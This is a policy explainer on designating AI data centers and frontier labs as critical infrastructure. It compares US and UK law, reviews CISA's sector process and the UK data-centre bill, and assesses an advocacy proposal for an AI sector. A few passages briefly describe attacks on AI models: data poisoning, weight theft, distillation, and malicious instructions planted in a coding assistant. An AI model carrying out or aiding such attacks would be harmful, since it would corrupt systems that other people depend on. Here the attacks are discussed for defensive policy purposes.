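# Designating frontier AI labs and data centers as critical infrastructure

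## What critical-infrastructure status changes

Critical infrastructure consists of systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, or public health and safety. Standard examples are power grids, waterworks, telephone networks and payment systems. Many governments keep an official list of such systems, and designation means adding a sector, company or facility to that list. Designated industries receive security help and threat intelligence from the state, and in some cases take on legal duties.

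The growth of artificial intelligence has made data centers and frontier labs new candidates for critical-infrastructure status. Data centers house the servers that run AI models and most online services. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United Kingdom added data centers to its list of critical infrastructure in September 2024. The United States has given neither data centers nor labs a sector of their own, and members of Congress, think tanks and officials disagree about whether it should, partly because it is unclear what the status does in law.

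### The American and British definitions

Congress wrote the US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001 (42 U.S.C. § 5195c). It covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

The British government defines critical national infrastructure (CNI) as elements of infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" could do major damage to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state.

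The two definitions give the same result for a blackout or a bombed building, but they differ more over theft and tampering. A thief who copies a lab's model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) leaves the original running, so there is no incapacity or destruction in the ordinary sense. The British word "compromise" easily covers this theft. An American official could still argue that a lab is critical because its failure would do grave harm, and then protect its weights along with the rest of the lab, but Congress seems to have had outages in mind.

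Neither definition names an industry. That happens in the lists, which the executive branch draws up.

### How a US sector is created and run

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22, 2024) sets out the current US list of critical infrastructure sectors. It replaced an Obama-era directive and kept the same 16 sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater.

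A new sector would normally start with a recommendation. In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress told the secretary of homeland security to review the list and propose additions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then drew up four tests for candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper that argues for an AI sector, sets them out:

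- The candidate is a collection of assets, systems or networks that perform a common function for the economy, government or society.
- Its disruption would have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health and safety.
- Existing regulation, policy and governance do not adequately manage the risks of the sector as a whole.
- The sector would gain from the coordination that designation offers.

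The president makes the decision and can reject a proposed sector even when the case for it is good. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy under these tests, but Biden made neither a sector in 2024. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. Uniqueness of risk is not one of CISA's four tests, so advocates for AI have to satisfy the written criteria and also persuade a White House that may apply others.

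Once a sector exists, the president assigns it a sector risk management agency, the federal body that works with its companies on their risks. The Treasury fills this role for financial services, for example, and the Department of Energy does so for energy. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, testified to a House subcommittee in April that DHS leads or co-leads 10 of the 16 sectors and has passed the work for nine of them to CISA. CISA's director also serves as national coordinator across all the sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024).

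The companies in a sector form a sector coordinating council, and the federal, state and local agencies concerned form a government coordinating council. The federal agency responsible for the sector and the companies' council are supposed to keep a security plan for the sector up to date. Many industries also run an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies exchange threat information with each other and with government. An industry can have an ISAC without being designated critical infrastructure, as the space industry has since 2019.

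NSM-22 required sector plans to be updated every two years, but some have gone more than a decade without an update, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026). For communications, one of the two sectors that partly cover data centers, Montgomery found that the latest publicly available plan dated from 2015. CISA had given a newer one to congressional auditors in September 2025 but had apparently not posted it online.

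NSM-22 appears to still be in force. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal preparedness and infrastructure-protection policies, and Mondaq's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* pointed out that it could lead to large revisions. But in June 2026 Warner's office still described the 16 sectors as designated under NSM-22. Since the list is set by a presidential memorandum, a president can change it by signing another.

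### What the status brings by itself

Most of the direct benefits are services. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists help with incident response and with keeping operations running, cybersecurity software, access to federal network-monitoring tools, and tailored real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Agencies also consider the status when deciding where to spend limited resources, which may be the most valuable benefit in a crisis that affects many industries at once.

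How much help a company receives depends on what the agencies can provide, and CISA has been able to provide less since 2025. Montgomery told the subcommittee that, by CISA's own assessment, 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant. Press reports put staff cuts as high as 95 percent in its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handles relations with outside partners, and the White House budget proposal for 2027 would cut a further $707 million. However, Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people.

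There is also little evidence on how well the help works. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that CISA assess the effectiveness of its support for the communications sector. According to Montgomery, that recommendation was still open five years later.

Because a sector can contain thousands of companies, the government also sets priorities among individual companies and assets. NSM-22 provides for a non-public list of systemically important entities, meaning individual companies or assets whose failure would have widespread effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* explains that the list is meant to help the government decide where to act first. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November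 2026 CISA also picked about 100 vital companies for targeted talks on hardening their systems. A large data center operator could in principle receive such attention under the existing sectors, and many companies in a newly designated industry might never receive it.

### What takes another law

NSM-22 is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot by itself require a private company to report a breach or meet a security standard. To impose such requirements, the government needs an act of Congress or a regulator with powers that Congress has already granted. Nuclear plants, for example, face strict security rules because of the statutes that govern nuclear power, and they would face them even if the list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors did not exist.

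The main example of a duty that does build on the list is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It focuses on the same 16 sectors, as JD Supra noted when NSM-22 came out, but Congress left CISA to decide by regulation which companies within them must report and which incidents count. A covered company would have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

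That regulation is not yet in force. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final version, and sent it to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still pending there on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organizations may report voluntarily, and a federal program can protect what they submit from disclosure.

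It is hard to predict which companies the final CIRCIA rule will cover. CISA has not released the text, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it was unclear how far the agency had changed its proposal after companies objected to the scope and burden. The 2024 version would have covered any company in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors larger than the federal small-business limits, along with some smaller ones. If that approach survives, a large data center operator in the information technology sector will have to report cyber incidents without any new designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents CIRCIA reporting as something an AI sector would bring, which is true for companies outside the existing sectors, but a separate AI sector would add much less for companies already in one.

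### CIPAC and its replacement

The coordinating councils need a legal exemption to meet in private. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, groups that advise US agencies must normally give public notice of their meetings, balance their membership and keep public records. Few companies will describe an unpatched weakness under those conditions. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) avoided these requirements through a power Congress had given DHS to exempt advisory committees from the act. Councils could meet privately at short notice and choose members for their expertise. The exemption did not cover the Freedom of Information Act, though many people believe it did, as a former CISA official points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

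In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended CIPAC. The sector councils still existed, but they could no longer give the government collective advice without triggering open-meeting rules. Montgomery testified that leaders in several sectors canceled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings. According to Smart Cities Dive, industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. A few other channels stayed open, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, but for more than a year the 16 sectors kept their status without one of its main practical benefits.

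On July 1, 2026, DHS established a successor to CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It restores the exemption and allows four types of council: for single sectors, cross-sector problems, industries that span several sectors, and regions. DHS set it up for two years and can renew it. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. A security officer at the health industry's ISAC said the government would have to address those legal risks before the new system could meet its goals. In September, CISA was still setting the system up.

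The industry councils may be the most useful change for AI companies. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists cloud providers and data center operators among the businesses that have long lacked "a natural home" in the sector system. CISA could give them a protected forum through an industry council without asking the president for a new sector.

CISA also gained more control over who takes part. Under CIPAC, the companies' councils largely governed themselves. Now the CISA director approves or removes council members, according to the former CISA official's commentary for CyberScoop. HSToday and Smart Cities Dive likewise describe a power to approve and appoint participants. CyberScoop's news coverage describes a broader power to add individual companies to existing critical infrastructure sectors, which, if correct, would let one official place OpenAI or Anthropic in the information technology sector.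 The narrower power is the safer reading. A council seat would let a lab into closed meetings, but it would not obviously make the lab a member of the sector under CIRCIA or any other law.

### Where data centers and labs stand today

Data centers are already part of the U.S. critical-infrastructure system. Montgomery told Congress that they and the cloud infrastructure they house fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under the communications sector. CISA is responsible for both. When advocates say the United States has not designated data centers, they mean that data centers have no sector of their own, with its own lead agency, council and plan. The shared arrangement has weak spots, such as the lapse of a task force in which CISA and the two sectors' councils worked on supply-chain risks. It expired in January 2026, and DHS had still not acted in April.

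The position of frontier labs is less clear. They sell software and online services, so they fit most naturally in the information technology sector, especially if they run their own data centers. But Americans for Responsible Innovation write that AI lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure, and former officials speak of coverage as still to come. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop he believes that at least frontier models will one day be covered, through either a new sector or an existing one. Bob Kolasky, a former director of CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually.

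These remarks are suggestive but not conclusive. Kolasky made the same prediction about data center operators, which the existing sectors already partly cover, so he may have meant a more explicit listing. There is no public register of sector members that a lab could check. A data center that stores a model's weights can therefore belong to a designated sector while the status of the company that trained the model remains debatable.

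## The case for designating data centers

Some officials agree with this split between the building and the company. They see the infrastructure as buildings, servers and networks, and AI as something that runs on them. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has said that the things AI runs on "are probably critical", while AI itself is a capability. This view is also practical, because a government can count buildings, measure their power supply and find their owners without having to decide which AI models matter to the country.

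Britain has taken roughly this approach since 2024. Its experience is a useful guide to what designation does for data centers and what requires further legislation.

### The British designation

On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, classed the UK's data centers as critical national infrastructure (CNI). They were the first addition to the list since space and defence in 2015. The status also covers cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In the press release *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, ministers promised the industry a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to security agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordinated access to the emergency services during an incident.

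The government added that the status would deter cybercriminals and reassure investors. It gave no evidence that the status would deter criminals, and there is little reason to expect it to, since ransomware gangs target data centers for the valuable data inside. It is more plausible that the status would reassure investors. Equinix, a large data center operator, and the trade association techUK welcomed the announcement, which is unsurprising because it offered help without imposing binding requirements.

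The designation imposed no duties. In a statement to Parliament, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), ministers said they wanted to understand how operators already managed their risks and to identify where the government could help. Eighteen months later, the UK government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, acknowledged that there were "currently no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

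Britain also did not create a new sector. The same statement to Parliament made data infrastructure a sub-sector of communications, much as the United States covers data centers through existing sectors. Britain differed by naming data centers explicitly and making one department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, responsible for them. But by July 2026 the new administration of Andy Burnham was facing questions in the House of Lords about disbanding the department, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

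### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

The duties are supposed to come from the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. It would make data centers an essential service under the 2018 regulations that set cybersecurity rules for industries such as energy and water. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.

The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons passed it in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On November 24 the Commons considered the Lords' changes and rejected one by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords are due to consider the bill again on December 7. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating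 data centres* explains that, even after the bill passes, ministers must make secondary legislation and produce codes of practice before the duties take effect, which gives operators time to prepare.

#### Which data centers it covers

The bill would cover data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt (MW). Rated IT load is the power supply to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold would be 10 MW for enterprise data centers, which serve only their owner's IT needs. Ministers could adjust the scope later.

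Large AI facilities would easily qualify. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts total UK capacity at about 2,000 MW and describes five government-designated AI Growth Zones, places that can support data centers of more than 500 MW. A training site on that scale would be far above either threshold, even if a frontier lab built it only for its own use.

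However, size is an imperfect guide to importance. A small site that processes payments may matter more to the public than a much larger one that stores video. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill, conceded in committee that capacity was a "proxy", according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Narayan said rules for critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depend on. Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, wanted to go further. Her amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would let Ofcom include a data center of any size if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

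The same problem affects the leading example the government uses to justify the new data center rules. In July 2022 two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heatwave, which took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. If the trust ran those sites only for itself, the new rules might not cover them, because they would need a load of 10 MW to qualify, which is probably far more than a group of hospitals uses. The trust might still be regulated, since the existing regulations already apply to large healthcare providers.

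#### What operators would have to do

Once designated as an essential service, an operator would have three months to give Ofcom its contact details and other basic information. It would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks, limit the effects of incidents and keep its service running. It would also have to report significant incidents, including near misses that could have had a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones, another member of the Lords, proposed removing near misses from the definition.

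Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that an operator must send an initial notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The 24-hour deadline is two days shorter than the 72 hours CIRCIA would allow in the United States.

Suppose these duties are in force, and a 30 MW facility rents space to banks and hospitals. At 9 a.m. on Monday its staff discover that an intruder has gained control of the cooling system. By noon the server halls have overheated and customers' machines are shutting down. The operator would then have to do the following:

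- **By 9 a.m. on Tuesday:** send Ofcom an initial notice that identifies the company, the affected service and the incident. The NCSC receives it too.
- **By 9 a.m. on Thursday:** send a fuller report on the nature of the incident, its consequences and its potential impact, as far as the operator knows them.
- **After the full report:** work out which customers the incident has probably harmed, tell them what happened and keep them informed.

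The clock probably starts with the discovery at 9 a.m., because an intruder in the cooling system could clearly cause a serious outage. The outage would be reportable even without an intruder, for example if the cooling equipment had broken down. Secondary legislation will specify how to judge whether an impact is significant.

This order of steps could delay warnings to customers. A bank will notice at once that its servers are down, but it may not know that an intruder caused the outage or that its data is at risk. If the operator uses the full 72 hours, it has no legal duty to warn the bank until Thursday, and the bank would have to rely on its contract for an earlier warning.

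Ofcom could demand information, interview staff and inspect the building. If the operator had broken its duties, Ofcom could order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines for a continuing breach. A company that also sells cloud services from the building could be regulated by the Information Commissioner as well, who oversees cloud providers.

Singapore, like Britain, uses a statute to impose binding obligations on data centers. In October 2026 its parliament passed a law that will require licenses for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

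#### The bill and AI

Some members of the Lords tried to extend the bill from data centers to the AI running in them. Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's rules for digital services covered large language models and chatbots. Lord Clement-Jones and Kidron also proposed letting ministers order operators to shut down data centers or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and practice using it.

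On October 19 the UK government tabled a more modest measure, an amendment that should help it learn how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry.

### The American hearing

A U.S. House Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Rep. Andy Ogles held a hearing on April 29, 2026 about how DHS supports data centers, telephone and internet networks, and satellites. Its four witnesses agreed that these systems were vital and that the government was doing too little to help protect them. In their written testimony, none of them asked for a separate data center sector.

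Montgomery came closest to calling for designation. He wanted Congress to make space systems the 17th critical-infrastructure sector, with NASA as the responsible agency. For data centers, he asked only that Congress require CISA to explain where they and cloud services fit among the existing sectors. Lawmakers could then judge whether data centers needed stronger support.

A separate sector would solve a smaller problem for data centers than for space. Both industries are entangled with other sectors, which is why Montgomery argued that space needs its own. But responsibility for space is split among CISA, NASA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and other bodies, whereas CISA already handles both of the sectors that include data centers.

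Data centers may find it hardest to coordinate with the power industry, which belongs to a different sector and a different department. Montgomery warned that data centers' demand for electricity is speeding up the digitization of the grid. He said this could make the grid more resilient, but not if utilities install Chinese-made components in its most important controls. He called for data center companies, energy providers, the Department of Energy and CISA to work together on this. A new data center sector would not by itself bring the Department of Energy into the discussion, although a cross-sector council under ANCHOR-CI might.

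The industry witnesses were more interested in fixing existing arrangements. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the space industry's ISAC, said its members regard space systems as critical but declined to recommend a government structure for protecting them. The ISAC has more than 120 members and has run its own watch center since 2023, although space is not a designated sector. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, which represents broadband companies, asked Congress to align existing powers "rather than adding new, overlapping requirements". He was discussing supply-chain security, where several agencies already claim authority over the same equipment, but his objection would apply equally to a data center sector with its own rules.

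Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's ISAC, gave the most direct evidence about data centers. His organization already has a special interest group for them. CISA had been studying how data centers and other systems depend on each other and wanted to meet the group, but the meetings never took place because government shutdowns had put the CISA staff on furlough. Both sides were apparently willing to meet, and a new sector would have added nothing while the staff were on furlough. This is a serious problem for the argument that designation would bring better protection.

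Algeier proposed assigning named CISA analysts to the sectors, and suggested that one person could cover information technology, communications and space. Such an analyst could be more useful to data centers than a new council, provided the analyst had time for them. Ransomware alone would keep the analyst busy, since Algeier's organization counted 746 incidents in the information technology sector in 2025, up from 300 the year before.

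CISA has been shifting its attention from whole sectors to key assets. As part of this shift, it picked roughly 100 companies in November 2026 for talks on hardening their systems. This approach fits Andersen's view well, because CISA can single out an important data center and leave an unimportant one alone. It also weakens the case for a new sector, because CISA can do this under the current list of sectors.

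### The 2025 outage and the 2026 strikes

In October 2025 a fault affecting the domain name system, which computers use to find each other on the internet, disrupted one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Venmo, Coinbase, Snapchat and parts of Amazon's own business suffered outages. The disruption also reached AT&T, Delta, Zoom and some global banks. Montgomery told the subcommittee that the outage lasted less than a day but may have cost the global economy billions of dollars. He attributed it to a simple misconfiguration and argued that sabotage would have caused a longer and worse outage.

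The outage is good evidence that cloud services meet the ordinary test for critical infrastructure. It is weaker evidence for protecting buildings, because the fault lay in the software that ran the service. Guards, flood defenses and backup generators would not have prevented it. The British designation addresses this by including cloud operators, and an American one would need to do the same. Even a designation that includes them would not prevent every major outage. When Kyle announced the British designation, he cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which disrupted 60 percent of family doctors' practices in the UK. A faulty security update to customers' own computers caused that incident, and no rule about data centers would have stopped it.

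Data centers are vulnerable to physical attack. In March 2026, Iran attacked two AWS data centers in the Middle East with drones, claiming that it wanted to identify their role in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence activities. According to Montgomery, one attack caused no substantial disruption, but the other cut off millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi from transportation, food delivery and financial services. He judged that the strikes had failed to degrade US military capabilities.

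The strikes support the claim that hostile governments now see data centers as targets, but they are weaker evidence of what US designation would achieve. The buildings were in the Gulf, far from the emergency services and local officials that CISA works with, and protection from drones depends mainly on air defense. Montgomery himself thought Russia and China were more likely to launch cyberattacks than missile strikes on the US homeland. Threat intelligence and help with incident response would be more useful against cyberattacks.

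So few companies serve so many customers that one mistake can interrupt banks, airlines and messaging apps at the same time. Montgomery testified that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the market. He took this figure from a blog post by CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, and it should be treated as approximate because it appears to describe the market for cloud services rather than data center capacity. In the UK, according to the British government, ten operators earn 80 percent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity. This concentration also means that a government could reduce much of the risk by working closely with a handful of companies, which again favors designating key assets over a large new sector.

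None of the services that Montgomery listed was an AI model. The outage and the strikes show how much people depend on cloud computing in general, and they would be just as worrying without AI. Whether the argument extends to AI depends on whether a data center trains models or runs them for customers. If a site that only trains models goes offline for a day, its owner loses time and money, but the public may not notice. A site that runs finished models for customers is more like the AWS region that failed in 2025. If it went offline, a hospital or bank that uses one of those models in its daily work would lose access to it, and the harm would depend on how quickly it could switch to another model or go back to working without one. Montgomery's testimony does not estimate this.

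The size thresholds in the British bill don't account for what a data center is used for. A huge training site would qualify automatically because of its power supply, while a much smaller site running a model that hospitals rely on might have to qualify in some other way. A data center can also work perfectly while the lab using it suffers a disaster, such as the theft of its model weights.

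## The case for designating the whole AI sector, including frontier labs

The United States would need a wider designation than Britain's to protect labs as well as the buildings they use. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov proposed one in *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They want the president to make AI its own critical-infrastructure sector.

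### What the sector would contain

Kelly and Maksimov define the sector as the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. It has four parts:

- model development, which includes the design, training, testing and weights of models, and takes place largely at frontier labs
- computing facilities, such as data centers and the hardware inside them
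- AI hardware, from chip design to fabrication plants and their supply chain
- delivery, meaning the platforms that run finished models for customers on a large scale

The sector would also include other infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as a power plant on an AI data center's site. The wider grid would stay in the energy sector.

This definition could cover very many companies, many of which already belong to another sector. To narrow it, Kelly and Maksimov propose that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they do, which industries use them and how they could affect health, safety and security. The government would use the results to choose the sector's members. That is sensible, but it postpones the hardest decision, so a small lab could not tell from the proposal whether it would be included.

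### Why one company cannot do it alone

The main argument for designating AI as a sector is that a handful of companies build the foundation models, general-purpose models that other businesses adapt for their own products. A flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. The companies also train their models on much of the same data, so different models may fail in the same way at the same time.

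Kelly and Maksimov describe several ways to exploit this. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data that makes the model misbehave. The damage is hard to spot because a model's answers vary anyway and may look normal. An attacker can also steal the weights, and a 2024 RAND study they cite counted 38 distinct ways to attempt this. Through distillation, an attacker can copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending it a huge number of queries and training a new model on the answers.

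Labs have strong commercial reasons to defend themselves, but each sees mainly the attacks on its own systems and lacks the government's intelligence about foreign hackers. If a foreign company spread its queries over hundreds of accounts at three labs, each lab might notice nothing unusual, but comparing their records could reveal the whole campaign.

The evidence for these threats is uneven. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. The incident shows how quickly one compromised AI product can reach many organizations. But the attacker tampered with an extension that programmers install rather than a foundation model, and software companies faced that kind of attack long before AI.

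The evidence on distillation is better. In April 2026 the White House science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, and told federal agencies to work with companies on information sharing and countermeasures. So the government takes the threat seriously, but it ordered this cooperation without making any designation.

### What the proposal asks for

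The president would create the sector in a national security memorandum. Kelly and Maksimov want the memorandum to do the following:

- assign a sector risk management agency for AI, which would work with other agencies and companies on security standards
- identify AI companies or assets as systemically important entities, so that the government helps them first
- direct the intelligence agencies to assess threats to the sector and share the results with industry where the law allows
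- add AI to the national risk management plan, a summary for the president that is due every two years
- let the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense

They also expect designation to bring AI companies under CIRCIA's reporting duties, although that depends on the final rule.

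Some of this would add little now. DHS had said it would publish the first national risk management plan in 2025, but Montgomery testified in April 2026 that it still had not appeared.

Other requests go beyond the memorandum. CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would publish security baselines for AI data centers. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the centers' physical, cyber and personnel security and develop enforceable standards with the companies. Congress would also fund grants through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for research on defenses against attacks that few companies can study alone, such as inferring encryption keys from a data center's sound or power use.

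For labs, the intelligence assessments and the priority list are probably the most valuable items, because they deal with state-backed hackers and concern only a few companies. Neither needs a new sector, because CISA is shifting toward what Andersen calls the "crown jewels" of critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. More information sharing would also be resisted by people who fear surveillance of the industry's critics, the subject of Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026).

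### CISA's four tests applied to labs

Kelly and Maksimov apply CISA's tests to AI as a whole. Frontier labs alone have a good case for meeting three of the tests, but their case on the test of debilitating effects is unproven.

#### A common function

Labs pass this test easily, since they all train general-purpose models that other organizations use. The full sector is more varied. A chip factory and a chatbot service belong to the same supply chain but face quite different dangers. But the energy sector is similarly varied, so this probably doesn't rule out designating the whole AI sector.

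#### Debilitating effects

Most of the figures Kelly and Maksimov cite measure how much people use AI, but someone can use a tool every day and still manage without it for a week. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. In 2025, 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day.

Some of their other examples have little to do with frontier labs. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and energy companies have long run machine-learning models on data from grid sensors. Many of these systems would keep working if OpenAI went offline.

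The military examples are stronger, because an AI failure during a battle could kill people. American forces used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran, and the Pentagon plans to build Palantir's Maven system into command and control across the armed forces.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that interruptions at AI data centers could set off failures in other critical systems. The think tank wants at least $2 billion more for the data centers' cyber and physical defenses by 2030. Its argument supports designating data centers more directly than it supports designating labs, because a customer may be able to switch to another lab's model if computing capacity is available. Switching would not help, however, if several models shared a flaw. Advocates still need evidence of how disruptive a data center outage or a shared model flaw would be.

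#### Gaps in existing frameworks

Labs probably pass this test too. GAO, the congressional audit office, found gaps in DHS's guidance for the AI risk assessments that agencies prepared for the existing sectors, including on how to identify risks and judge their seriousness. DHS agreed to fix the gaps. But those assessments concern the use of AI in places like power plants and banks, so even complete ones would mostly not cover the security of the labs.

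An executive order makes CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they do not protect it from theft.

#### A benefit from coordination

The benefit of sharing threat information is large in principle, because competing labs face the same foreign hackers, but the government has been slow to provide it. The White House ordered an information-sharing center for AI in 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February Andersen could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished. Creating a formal sector might press officials to complete the center, but it might equally face the same delays.

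### Stolen weights and the word "incapacity"

The phrase "incapacity or destruction" in the statutory definition creates a harder problem. Kelly and Maksimov quote it and treat weight theft as a major threat, but they do not explain how copying a model incapacitates it. The table gives one interpretation of the wording, not settled law.

| Harm | Effect on the lab's service | Fit with "incapacity or destruction" |
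|---|---|---|
| An attack or power failure takes the models offline | It stops | Fits, if enough essential work depends on the models |
| An attacker erases the weights and their backups | It stops until the lab trains a new model | Fits on the same condition |
| Poisoned data makes a model unreliable | It continues, with bad or malicious answers | Fits if users have to abandon the model, and otherwise needs a wider reading |
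| A thief copies the weights | It continues as before | Needs a wider reading |
| A competitor distills the model | It continues as before | Needs a still wider reading, since the main loss is one of commercial or strategic advantage |

A wider reading would count the harm a thief could do with the stolen model. Hackers might use it to find flaws in a utility's software and cause a blackout. That would certainly incapacitate the power grid, but the grid is already on the list. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice quotes Maksimov as warning that an attack on AI systems could lead to the "incapacitation" of healthcare, finance and manufacturing at once. Her warning fits the statute if those industries fail because the attack disables the AI, but much less well if the AI keeps running and someone uses a copy to attack them.

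Advocates can still argue that a lab qualifies because of the harm its failure would do, and that designation also brings help with protecting its model weights. Similarly, a bank is critical because the economy would suffer if payments stopped, but the government can also help it prevent the theft of customer records.

This works less well for a lab with a dangerous model and few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Even CISA was not among the first agencies with access, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. A day-long Mythos outage would have inconvenienced few people then, but theft of the model could have been a disaster. Anthropic would probably qualify anyway because of its more widely used models, but a lab that kept its best work private might not.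 Congress could close this gap by including "compromise" in the definition, as Britain does.

### The space and bioeconomy precedents

Advocates of an AI sector would also have to overcome the reasoning that kept space systems and the bioeconomy off the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, had made a strong case for space in 2023. It pointed out that adversaries had already attacked and spied on space systems, that other sectors depended on them, that they had unusual technical features and that much of their ground infrastructure was abroad. Advocates now make much the same points about AI, citing the attacks on data centers in the Gulf.

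Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI differs from the bioeconomy and space. Its risks are more distinctive than the bioeconomy's, since they include poisoning, weight theft, distillation and an unusual dependence on a few models. AI also has no authority comparable to the regulators that space already had, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications.

Their answer on the bioeconomy is fairly persuasive. Many industries have secrets worth stealing, but stolen model weights are easier to use than a stolen chip design, because the thief needs only enough computers to run them and doesn't have to build a factory.

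Kelly and Maksimov's answer on space is weaker, because officials objected to its overlap with other sectors and did not mention existing regulation. Kelly and Maksimov describe AI as embedded in finance, energy, government and software, so officials could raise the same objection to AI. Montgomery argues that space's overlap with other sectors calls for a single responsible agency. That would be a better response, but it has not yet succeeded for space.

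### The dispute over the lead agency

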